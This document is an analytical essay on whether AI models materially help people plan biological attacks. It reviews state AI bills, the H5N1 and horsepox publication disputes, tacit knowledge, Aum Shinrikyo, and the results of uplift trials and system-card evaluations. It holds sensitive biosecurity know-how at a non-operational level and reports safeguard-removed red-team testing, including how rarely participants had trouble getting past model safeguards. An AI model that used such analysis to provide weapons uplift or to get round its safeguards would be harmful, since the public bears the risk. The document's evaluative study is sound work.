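1. Findings that could help someone make a dangerous virus lie scattered through a huge technical literature, most of it written to understand or prevent disease.
2. Few people can recognise which findings matter, discard the wrong ones and combine the rest.
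3. Nearly all of those people would never misuse what they know.
4. An AI system could supply the same skill to anyone who asks.
5. More of the people who want to cause a catastrophe would then be able to plan one.

On this view, open publication has been fairly safe because the skill and the motive rarely occur in the same person. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30,000 people can combine the scattered papers today, that all of them could also do the laboratory work, and that one person in a million would start a pandemic if they could. The expected number of capable attackers is 0.03. If AI gave the same planning skill to 300 million more people, about 300 of them would have the motive. Even if only one in 10,000 of those could do the laboratory work, the expected number of capable attackers would double to 0.06. If none of them could, AI would add no capable attackers, so much of the dispute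 is about laboratory skill.

Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist and co-founder of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, spoke in Sacramento in August 2024 about the risk that AI could help someone cause a pandemic. Courthouse News' *California AI regulation bill heads to must-pass hearing* reports that he spoke after a demonstration for legislators, the day before an Assembly committee was due to decide whether SB 1047 would go to a floor vote. He said that an attacker would need to infect only a handful of people to cause a pandemic, and that nobody should build an AI that could help with this before there was a defence against it. He said the models of the day were not good enough, because their errors would mislead an attacker, but he thought they might become good enough in two to five years, a period that began in August 2026. Many in his field found the fear plausible, though not everyone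 shared it.

OpenAI had described the problem in terms closer to Calvin's when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Outside experts put the same questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons to the model and to ordinary search engines. In some cases the model saved several hours without losing accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) concluded that a key risk was the model's ability to produce "publicly accessible but difficult-to-find information" and compile it in a form non-experts could understand. It added that the information would be most useful to people without scientific training.

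That conclusion went somewhat further than the test supported. The people who saved time were experts, and OpenAI did not report a trial with novices. The experts also found many answers too vague to use, and longer answers were more likely to contain mistakes. Still, the versions of the exemption differ on exactly the material the phrase describes. The June 2024 wording of SB 1047 would have exempted it, the August wording probably would not have, and SB 53 is unclear.

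The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons* replied that much, if not all, of this information was already available to anyone with "above average search capabilities". This is a fair objection to the idea that GPT-4 revealed secrets, but it is weaker evidence that an ordinary person could have found the information, since an ordinary person does not have above-average search skills.

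### Two disputes over publication

Long before chatbots could combine known work in new ways, scientists were arguing about whether such combinations could be dangerous. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

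Defenders of full publication said the techniques were standard and the important genetic changes had already been found in nature, though not all together. The board worried about the complete result, which nobody had published. The Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript as controlled technology and required him to get an export licence before sending it to the journal.

In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within a few months. The board thought that the new versions would not immediately enable misuse and that the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous strains in the wild. Because its reversal rested partly on these benefits, it did not establish that a combination of known parts is harmless.

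The horsepox dispute is closer to the question the AI laws raise. In January 2018, researchers including Ryan Noyce and David Evans of the University of Alberta reported that they had made horsepox, a virus that may be extinct in nature, from manufactured DNA. They wanted a smallpox vaccine with fewer side effects. Horsepox does not make people ill, but it is a close relative of smallpox. The journal *PLOS Pathogens* then invited four commentaries. *Horsepox* (Coyne, 2018) introduced them as deliberately differing perspectives.

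In *Synthetic viruses*, Thiel (2018), the paper's academic editor, argued that it changed little because other scientists had already reported the individual steps, some of them decades earlier. The publisher's own review committee also found no new information "specifically enabling the creation of a smallpox virus". Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, replied that publishing the process lowered the technical hurdles to making smallpox, and that the benefits did not justify this. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018), the two scientists who did the experiments accepted that any method for assembling horsepox could also be used for smallpox.

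Thiel and Inglesby could both be right about the facts, because every step may have been known before anyone knew that the steps would work together. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, scientists had thought it infeasible to synthesize a virus of this family until Evans's team did so. Knowing that something works is useful in itself, as it was for the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment.

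In the fourth commentary, *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, Esvelt (2018) agreed that the possibility "was hardly a secret to anyone familiar with synthetic biology". But he argued that most people would never have connected the earlier work on harmless organisms with dangerous viruses, and that news reports about horsepox drew the connection for them. Esvelt was separating what a specialist could work out from what the public could, six years before SB 1047 tried to do so.

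He also thought that repeating public information can add danger. Some Wikipedia articles summarise hazardous research and cite the technical papers, and he deliberately gave no citations when he mentioned these articles. He argued that each link seems nearly harmless, but that together they make dangerous details accessible to everyone. If he is right, the exemption is mistaken even in its easiest case, where a chatbot repeats an encyclopedia. But he did not estimate how much danger one more repetition adds, and it may be close to none for a page that already comes up first in a search.

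### Protocols that did not travel

The main objection is that lack of access to papers was never the real obstacle to making biological weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that people who assess the threat give far too much weight to written information and too little to tacit knowledge. Her best evidence comes from the Soviet Union. A Russian institute designed anthrax and smallpox weapons and sent detailed protocols and samples to factories elsewhere, but the factories could not produce either weapon until the designers came to help. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, the anthrax weapon took five years, much of it spent adapting the process to local equipment, skills and conditions, and the final product differed from the original.

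These were trained staff in a state programme who had the full instructions. A novice with a chatbot would have less to work with, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that a novice could not tell which of the chatbot's instructions were wrong. She drew a similar lesson from the American and Soviet programmes in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), where she found that even gathering the relevant information and expertise does not guarantee success.

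Kathleen Vogel, a professor at Arizona State University, also stresses the limits of what people can write down. In *AI and bio threat assessments*, she says that AI systems work with codified data and cannot help evaluate the tacit side of weapons work, and that AI-assisted weapons development remains a distant possibility. She mainly examines whether governments could use AI to detect weapons programmes. Her point about tacit knowledge seems to apply to attackers too, but she does not test this.

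Sceptics argue, in part, that similar warnings have been made before. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* quotes an earlier prediction that synthetic biology would mount a "sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge", and *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* treats the idea that biology is becoming easy for outsiders as a source of myths. Past premature warnings are a good reason to ask for evidence, but they are a weaker guide to a tool that can answer questions during an experiment, which earlier technologies could not do.

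### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the largest known biological weapons programme outside a government. It had millions of dollars, its own buildings, a medical doctor and a chief biologist with doctoral training in virology. In the early 1990s it tried two biological agents and sprayed large quantities of liquid around Tokyo, but apparently harmed nobody. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes a member who fell into a fermenting tank, nearly drowned and showed no sign of illness. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, eventually suspected that Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

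Bleek draws on interviews with cult members by a team under Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. The most likely explanation for the failure is that the cult never had a dangerous strain of either organism. Even with one, it would probably have failed later, because its members had little experience with bacteria and their equipment was crude. Danzig said that such work takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He said that a properly trained person can make chemical weapons by following the recipe. The cult's chemists made nerve gas that killed people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The tacit-knowledge objection is therefore weaker for chemical weapons, which the AI laws also cover.

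Aum's work on biology doesn't clearly support either side. Bleek thinks bungling mattered as much as the inherent difficulty, and that a future group might be less inept. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, mentions a hypothesis that the chief biologist misunderstood an elementary fact about one of the organisms, which ChatGPT readily explained in June 2023. But the biologist also failed at a laboratory procedure for which he had the protocols. Sandbrink thinks tailored advice might have helped him succeed, while Bleek considers the task almost certainly beyond the cult's abilities. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would expect a trained scientist to fail in this way even with a protocol.

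### How much can words convey?

The fullest reply to the objection comes from Brent and McKelvey (2025) in a paper for the research institute RAND, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, because people can put into words much of what makes a technical project succeed. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who completed a series of difficult chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 about a difficult virology task, and report that all three gave accurate instructions and guidance. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

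The dialogues show only that models could describe the work correctly, which answers the claim that the necessary advice cannot be written down. Nobody untrained then followed the advice in a laboratory, so the dialogues do not show that it would have been enough. Building the bomb took chemistry, a field in which Danzig also thought that recipes work. The bomber, Anders Behring Breivik, had also advocated biological weapons in his manifesto, but Bleek notes that no evidence emerged that he had the means to make one. However, all three models are now old, and their successors are much better at this kind of work.

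The two sides partly disagree about what tacit knowledge is. Sandbrink divides it into three kinds and expects AI to affect each differently. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that analysts often reduce it to the kind easiest to write down.

| Kind of knowledge | What AI might do, according to Sandbrink | Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily skill, such as handling a pipette | Very little, unless robots do the work | People learn it by working side by side, often without noticing |
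| Unwritten tips that a scientist could put into words | Supply many of them | A novice cannot judge the advice or adapt it to local conditions |
| Knowledge spread across a team | Replace some of it by drawing on many fields | It belongs to the team, and tends to disappear when the team separates |

They disagree most about teams. A model that has read widely could replace much of a team's shared knowledge if that knowledge is the sum of several specialisms, but not if it consists of habits the group developed by working together, which a model cannot have read about. The Soviet case supports the second view, because the designers had to travel to the factory. But the designers could not answer the factory staff's questions at any hour for years, as a chatbot could, so the case does not show how much of what they taught in person had to be demonstrated and how much could have been explained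 in words.

### Help for novices and help for specialists

SB 1047's ordinary-person test directly addresses the danger that a model will turn an untrained person into a competent attacker, but not the danger that a trained scientist will use one to work faster or to cover a gap in an adjacent field. A developer's argument that its model did not materially enable the harm is most persuasive when the attacker was already capable.

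The tacit-knowledge objection makes specialists more important, because if novices cannot use good advice, the people who gain most from it already have laboratory skills. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that experts can better interpret a model's answers, although they would still have to check them by experiment. The June 2025 version of the RAND paper *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* likewise criticizes the usual benchmarks for overlooking how AI can help skilled people as well as beginners.

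The line between experts and novices is not sharp. Aum's chief biologist had trained as a virologist but was working with bacteria, and he lacked the skills for that work. A model that can explain one field to a specialist from a neighboring field might help someone like him more than it would help a complete beginner or an expert on bacteria.

Specialists may also use software other than chatbots. Sandbrink expects chatbots mainly to spread existing abilities to more people, and biological design tools to extend what the most capable groups can do. Those tools are AI models trained on biological data that help scientists design proteins and, perhaps eventually, whole organisms. The state laws cover only general-purpose models, so they leave out most of these tools whether or not the exemption applies. But the two kinds of software are converging, because a chatbot can now operate a design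 tool for someone who does not know how to use it.

### Official assessments up to 2026

In January 2024 the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology found that chatbots did not significantly increase the risk of a biological weapon, because they gave no information beyond what was already on the internet. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (late 2024) quoted this with approval. The exemption rests on similar reasoning.

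The international reports on AI safety, which a large group of experts write for governments, have since moved away from that view. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported growing evidence that AI was lowering some barriers for both novices and experts. An October update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), said that although protocols for biological weapons may already be online, AI can give "more detailed, tailored, or accessible information". It called the evidence limited and contested. The most direct evidence comes from experiments comparing AI help with an internet search, and their results are mixed.

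The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that by February 2026, models matched or beat experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Major developers had also released some models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that these models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. The report describes the effect on actual risk as very uncertain, given the practical barriers to production. Being unable to rule out such help is much weaker than finding that it occurs, but it may be enough reason for a developer to act when deciding about a release.

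Company statements in 2026 are harder to interpret. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that models could help "people with minimal expertise" create biological threats, and Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model refuses 98 percent of bioweapons requests. A refusal rate measures how often a model declines to help, but it doesn't measure how useful the remaining answers are. How often a person can try again also matters. If each attempt had an independent 2 percent chance of success, a person who tried 50 times would have about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, though, and a company may notice and ban a persistent user.

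### Keeping the most dangerous data back

Some researchers would rather restrict the underlying data than argue over the answers an AI gives. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose sorting biological data into five levels. The lowest level would contain the vast majority of data and have no restrictions. The highest would contain data on changes that make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than its natural form. For the upper levels, they suggest secure facilities where approved scientists can run their programs on the data but cannot take it away, and where someone checks the results before release.

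There is some evidence that this could work. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of training, and both models then did worse on tasks involving viruses. But when another group, including some of the people who wrote the proposal, trained Evo 2 further on the kind of data its developers had left out, it improved on some of those tasks. Leaving data out therefore achieves little if anyone can download it and train the model on it, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues want to control access to the data itself. They admit that their levels rest on an untested assumption about which types of data matter most, and they would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that was causing a major outbreak.

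Controls like these would also make it harder for a developer whose model revealed the data to rely on SB 53's exemption, because data that only approved scientists can use is hardly "publicly accessible". But the proposal applies only to newly created data, so it would not affect the virology papers in Calvin's example, which are already in libraries.

*BioTIER* (2026) comes closer to that problem. It is a set of test questions that developers can use to check what a model refuses to answer, and it divides sensitive biology into two groups. The first is a tiny share of the most dangerous knowledge, which developers would keep out of training data and refuse to discuss with general users. The second is a wider group of topics, useful to science but open to misuse, which legitimate researchers could study through models with controlled access. A developer that followed this plan would sort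 topics by how dangerous they are and withhold some answers even if every fact in them was in print.

Leaving papers out of training works less well for a chatbot that can search the web, since the chatbot can still read them when a user asks. That may be why developers also use other safeguards. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists methods for making a trained model unlearn hazardous knowledge, screening users' requests, and making it harder to restore dangerous abilities through further training. Vetting users is an older idea. The H5N1 board wanted to give the full papers only to scientists and health officials who needed them, but in the few months before publication nobody found a workable way to decide who qualified.

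## Experiments comparing AI help with an internet search

Researchers have already run experiments much like the search trials that the two sides in an SB 1047 case might have commissioned. In these uplift trials, one group does a task with an AI system and the internet, and another does the same task with the internet alone. The internet-only group comes closest to measuring ordinary access, because it shows what people can reach without the model. The difference between the groups shows what the model adds.

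SB 1047's exemption would have depended on how many people succeed with the internet alone, while the question of whether a model "materially enabled" a harm depends more on how many additional people succeed with the model. Suppose 60 percent of untrained people succeed with the internet alone and 65 percent succeed with a chatbot. The information is then clearly within an ordinary person's reach. If the figures are 2 percent and 7 percent, the chatbot adds the same 5 percentage points, but hardly anyone succeeds without it.

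A high internet-only score is also easier to interpret than a low one. A participant who completes the task must have found the information, but one who fails may have missed it, misread it, run out of time or contaminated a sample. Researchers designed these trials to measure uplift, so they rarely separate those explanations.

### Two studies from early 2024

RAND and OpenAI published early trials within a week of each other in January 2024. The RAND trial, reported in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), had small teams plan a biological attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two AI models. Walsh (2024) counts 15 teams of three. AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that each team had up to 80 hours and that plans made with AI scored an average of 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale.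 With so few teams, chance could easily produce a gap that small.

According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI study reveals surprising role of AI in future biological threat creation*, OpenAI tested GPT-4 in an experiment with 100 individuals: 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned people in each group to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive.

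Walsh argued at the time that neither study settled anything and that both were more useful for planning better research. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because they tested models from 2023. The students were also an imperfect stand-in for the ordinary person, since many adults have never taken a university biology course.

### Specialists with half an hour and the web

Putting questions directly to AI models is cheaper than running these experiments. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in April 2025, consists of questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it has 279 questions, 172 of which require images, and excludes explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true statements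 and no false ones. With five statements there are 32 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 3 percent of the time.

Virologists who took the test averaged 22 percent, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and access to anything except AI models and colleagues. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, note that the leading model in the original study outscored 94 percent of the virologists, even on questions in their own specialities. By June 2026, Anthropic had reported a score of 56 percent for Claude Mythos 5 in the model's system card, the developer's description of a new model's abilities and risks.

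The virologists are effectively a group of specialists using only the internet. If they can answer only about a fifth of the questions in half an hour, an ordinary person would presumably answer fewer. The state could use this to argue that the answers are not reasonably accessible. A developer would reply that an attacker has months, and that someone who identifies four of five statements correctly gets no credit despite having found most of the information.

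The high score for Mythos 5 does not give either side much support on the exemption, because the test measures what the model knows, not what people could find without it. The score also does not show that anyone could build a weapon. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the test as measuring risk-relevant virology knowledge, not the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

### A two-day planning exercise

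Anthropic ran a trial with human participants to test Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the design. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic recruited participants through the contracting companies SepalAI and Mercor, and Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of key steps. The institute lists no comparable trial for the other six AI companies it examined.

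Zhang and colleagues call the uplift in this trial notable and say it contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on the model. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) also drew on several other tests, and the company concluded only that it could not rule out a dangerous level of help.

Groups this small leave a lot of room for chance. Suppose each group has nine people and individual scores typically vary by about 20 points out of 100 (an invented but plausible figure). The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, would then extend about 20 points on either side of the measured difference. If the AI group scored 30 points higher, the interval would run from about 10 to 50 points.

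The total score alone would also not be enough for a judge, because it combines steps that anybody could look up with steps that perhaps nobody in the internet-only group got right. The grades for each step would be much better evidence of which information people could not find without the model.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the largest trial so far, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory methods. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate for safety.

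Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. Staff taught them the safety rules but did not give them protocols or show them how to use the equipment. Participants had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Seventy-seven people, chosen at random, had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet alone. They could search scientific databases, watch videos and read forums, but they could not post questions, send emails or use AI, including the AI summaries in search results.

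The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Task | Succeeded with internet only (of 76) | Succeeded with AI (of 77) | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 59 (77.6%) | 63 (81.8%) | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Growing human cells | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
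| Assembling DNA | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |

Every interval includes zero, so the trial did not establish that AI helped with any single task, or that it was useless. The last row is compatible with AI causing ten more people in every hundred to fail, or seven more to succeed.

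The trial was too small for such a difficult task. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19 percent of the internet-only group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12 and 27 percent for the same groups. Only about 6 percent finished, so the trial had roughly a 36 percent chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds.

The results show some signs of a modest benefit. For growing cells, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about 6 percent of the time, just over the usual 5 percent cut-off. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80 percent with AI and 63 percent without, a difference that passes the cut-off. That comparison deserves less weight because it excludes people who dropped out, and because the researchers made several comparisons without adjusting for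 how many they made.

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

With only the internet, 55 percent of people with little experience succeeded at growing cells. A developer could use this result to argue that adequate instructions are public, even under a test that required half of ordinary people to succeed. But the result doesn't prove that an ordinary person would succeed, because the participants were more capable than most people. About four in five were undergraduates, half were in biological fields, and those who took a reasoning test averaged about 115, where the population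 average is 100.

The state could point out that only 7 percent of this capable group finished the core tasks with the internet alone. An ordinary person would probably do worse. But the exemption concerns access to *information*, and a person with perfect instructions can still kill the cells.

### Ten arts graduates, or nearly

Zhang and colleagues, at Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, tested novices on computer-based biology tasks. Ten people with backgrounds such as English literature, film and psychology answered most of the written questions, alternating between the internet alone and the internet plus AI models. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience did the longer tasks, each usually under only one of these conditions. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for many questions to 13 hours for the longest task.

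The ten novices are the closest match in these trials to SB 1047's ordinary person, although a few had studied computing or some science, and some participants had experience testing AI models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 5 percent with the internet alone and 28 percent with AI, compared with 22 percent for the virologists. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10 percent with the internet and 41 percent with AI, compared with 31 percent for experts with the internet.

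The gap between novices and experts who both had only the internet roughly measures the difference between ordinary and specialist access. It was 17 points on the first test and 21 on the second. The true gap may be wider, because the novices had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had at most 30. But the experts answered questions chosen to suit their fields, so the comparison isn't exact.

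Both groups got most questions wrong. So even a law that assumed a specialist reader would not exempt most of these answers if the specialist had only half an hour to find them. The choice of reader matters most for the questions that experts could answer and novices could not. A court would need results for individual questions, rather than averages, to identify them.

#### Four times better, or 12 points better

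Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it, and that accuracy rose from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, or roughly three and a half times as high. The two multiples differ because 4.16 is a ratio of odds. An accuracy of 5 percent means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which is an accuracy of about 18 percent (0.219 divided by 1.219).

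The absolute gain is about 12 percentage points, and people with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong. Both ratios look large partly because the starting score was so low. The same odds ratio would raise a score of 50 percent to 81 percent, but a score of 0.1 percent to only about 0.4 percent.

The 95 percent interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87. If the internet-only score is held at 5 percent, the score with AI could be from about 12 to 27 percent. Even 12 percent is a clear improvement, so this trial gives much stronger evidence of uplift than the laboratory trial.

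A state attorney general would probably quote the ratio, and a developer would quote the 12 points. The 5 percent matters more than either for an ordinary-person test, because it suggests that most people could not reasonably have reached these answers in the time allowed, whether or not a chatbot helps much. But most of the written results come from only ten people, so the figure is little evidence of how ability varies across the whole public.

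#### When everyone had the paper

AI produced no uplift on one task, a long virology problem for the participants with technical backgrounds. The researchers gave them the key published paper before they started. The internet-only group scored 58 percent and the AI group 53 percent, a difference that chance could explain. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI didn't help because participants only had to read the paper, not find it.

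If they are right, much of the advantage on the other tasks may have come from finding the right source. A developer would find it harder to claim the exemption for that kind of help under SB 1047 than under SB 53.

Only fifteen people did this task, so the result is only suggestive. It also doesn't show how well they would have done without the paper. A better experiment would compare four groups: people given AI, the paper, both, or neither. If the paper helped the internet-only group as much as AI did, finding the source would be the main obstacle. If AI still helped people who already had the paper, understanding it would be an obstacle too.

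The models in this trial had their usual safeguards, and about 90 percent of the people who used them gave no indication of difficulty getting past those safeguards. The researchers take this as evidence that the safeguards hardly reduced misuse. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the figure counts people who didn't mention difficulty in what they wrote, and some of the questions were about general biology that a safeguard would be unlikely to block.

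### Trials with trained biologists

The 2026 system cards contain more evidence about people who already have training. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. The virus and the method were already published, so the task tested whether people could assemble existing knowledge. Six participants had only the internet, ten had an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed.

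Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with Opus 4.6, and were significantly better than the internet-only group's. No protocol had fewer than two critical failures.

A rough calculation shows how a better score can leave the chance of success almost unchanged. Someone who averages 4.3 failures on 18 critical points gets each point right about 76 percent of the time. If the points were independent, the chance of getting all 18 right would be 0.76^18, or about 0.7 percent. An even chance would require getting each point right about 96 percent of the time. Real mistakes aren't independent, and a laboratory worker can notice and correct some of them, so the true numbers would be different. But a small further improvement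 could matter much more than the large one before it.

Anthropic also asked experts to rate Mythos Preview on a scale with distinctions similar to those in the legal dispute. The lowest rating meant that the model offered nothing useful beyond "textbooks/simple web search". The next meant that it could produce a rudimentary synthesis of published work, like a junior specialist. Higher ratings meant that it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and then to a world-leading one. The median expert chose the middle level, at which the model gives specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody chose the highest.

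Several experts said the model could do weeks of literature synthesis across fields in one session. They also found it weak at telling workable plans from unworkable ones. The model may therefore be better at collecting papers than at the judgement that synthesis also requires.

These ratings are relevant to SB 53's phrase "expert-level assistance", but they are opinions about how the model compares with a search engine or a specialist. The experts did not watch an ordinary person try to find the same information. One of them warned that the model may seem most helpful in unfamiliar fields partly because users can't see its mistakes there.

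Claude Mythos 5 did better on synthesis. Anthropic's June 2026 system card describes an exercise on protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using AI models. After 16 hours, two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

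Anthropic suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage in knowledge. That is possible, but every team had the model, so the experiment didn't measure how the generalists would have done with the internet alone. There were also only six teams, and even if all six had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five. The estimate of working days comes from the graders' judgement, not from teams that did the work without AI.

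The same card describes a chemistry trial that did have an internet-only group. Seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three used only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift, but one unusually strong or weak chemist could greatly change the average of a three-person group.

None of these specialists resembles an ordinary person, so an internet-only group of biologists with doctorates cannot show what the public can access. But if such a group fails at something, an ordinary person would almost certainly fail too. The trials are also relevant to whether a model materially contributed to an attack by someone with training. Anthropic treats that question as less settled than whether models help beginners. It judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gave limited uplift to people who otherwise lack the ability to develop weapons, but it was uncertain how much the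 model might speed up people with expertise.

### Why plans, test answers and laboratory work give different results

The laboratory trial found no clear benefit from AI help, while the trial of computer-based tasks found a large one. Both used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't be the main reason the results differ.

A test question helps the person answering it, because its writer knew the subject, used the right technical terms and included the details that matter. A novice in a laboratory who sees that the cells look odd has to work out what to ask. Hong and colleagues think novices often could not recognise a wrong answer or come up with the right follow-up question. In the DNA task, people with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet-only group, but were no quicker to request the correct ones,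 because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in written tests. On most of them, the models alone scored higher than novices who used them. In a molecular biology test, for example, models alone scored 49 percent and novices with AI scored 25 percent. Some novices evidently had access to a correct answer but did not submit it.

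Tacit knowledge probably matters too, since both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the course of the trial, people with AI grew less convinced that it helped them, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have.

The internet-only group also had a chance to catch up in the laboratory, because participants could repeat each task as often as they liked and could see from a failed attempt that something was wrong. Those who managed to grow the cells typically took four attempts without AI and three with it. A strong advantage after two days of planning may shrink over eight weeks of trial and error, though an attacker in a hurry would still value the time saved.

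A written plan falls between the two. It requires more organisation than a test answer, but graders can give credit for sections that would never work in practice, as the protocol trial shows. Nobody has to buy materials, keep equipment running or discover that a later step depends on an earlier mistake.

The laboratory trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because Active Site supplied the building, equipment and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into one continuous project. The trial was harder in one respect, because participants could not ask a knowledgeable person for help. The AI models it used were already old by December 2026, so its estimate of what AI adds is probably too low for current models. The internet-only results should go out of date more slowly, because the web without AI changes less from year to year.

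### Using a trial as evidence

Written tests are the closest match to SB 1047's exemption, because they measure whether people can get the right information. Laboratory trials are better evidence of whether a model materially contributed to a harm, because an attacker has to turn information into something physical. A developer could reasonably object if the state used a written test to prove that its model enabled an attack, as could the state if the developer used failures in a laboratory to argue about what information was public.

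SB 53's exemption doesn't mention people's abilities, so a success rate would not decide a case under it. An experiment's records might be more useful than its results. Hong and colleagues logged what participants searched for and which sites they used. If someone in an internet-only group found a page that closely matched a model's answer, the developer could cite a specific public source and show that someone had reached it without AI. If all 76 people failed to find such a page, that would help the state less, since one might still exist.

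The parties would also have to agree which version of the model to consider. Anthropic removed the safeguards for its planning and protocol trials, and Active Site used models without safety classifiers. Testing this way is sensible for finding out what a model could do if its safeguards failed, but it overstates what most users can get. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company releases Fable 5.1 for general use with extra safeguards in fields such as biology. A trial of the unprotected version would be good evidence against a developer if an attacker had bypassed the safeguards or stolen the model, but weaker evidence about an ordinary customer's conversation.

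A company's statements about its own tests could matter as much as the results. Anthropic writes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the model could give a malicious actor "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". A state lawyer would quote that sentence if Anthropic later argued that the model's answers were already public. Anthropic could reply that a capability is different from information, and that the model might combine public facts faster or better than any other source. The court would then return to the question of whether the exemption covers synthesis, which no experiment can settle.

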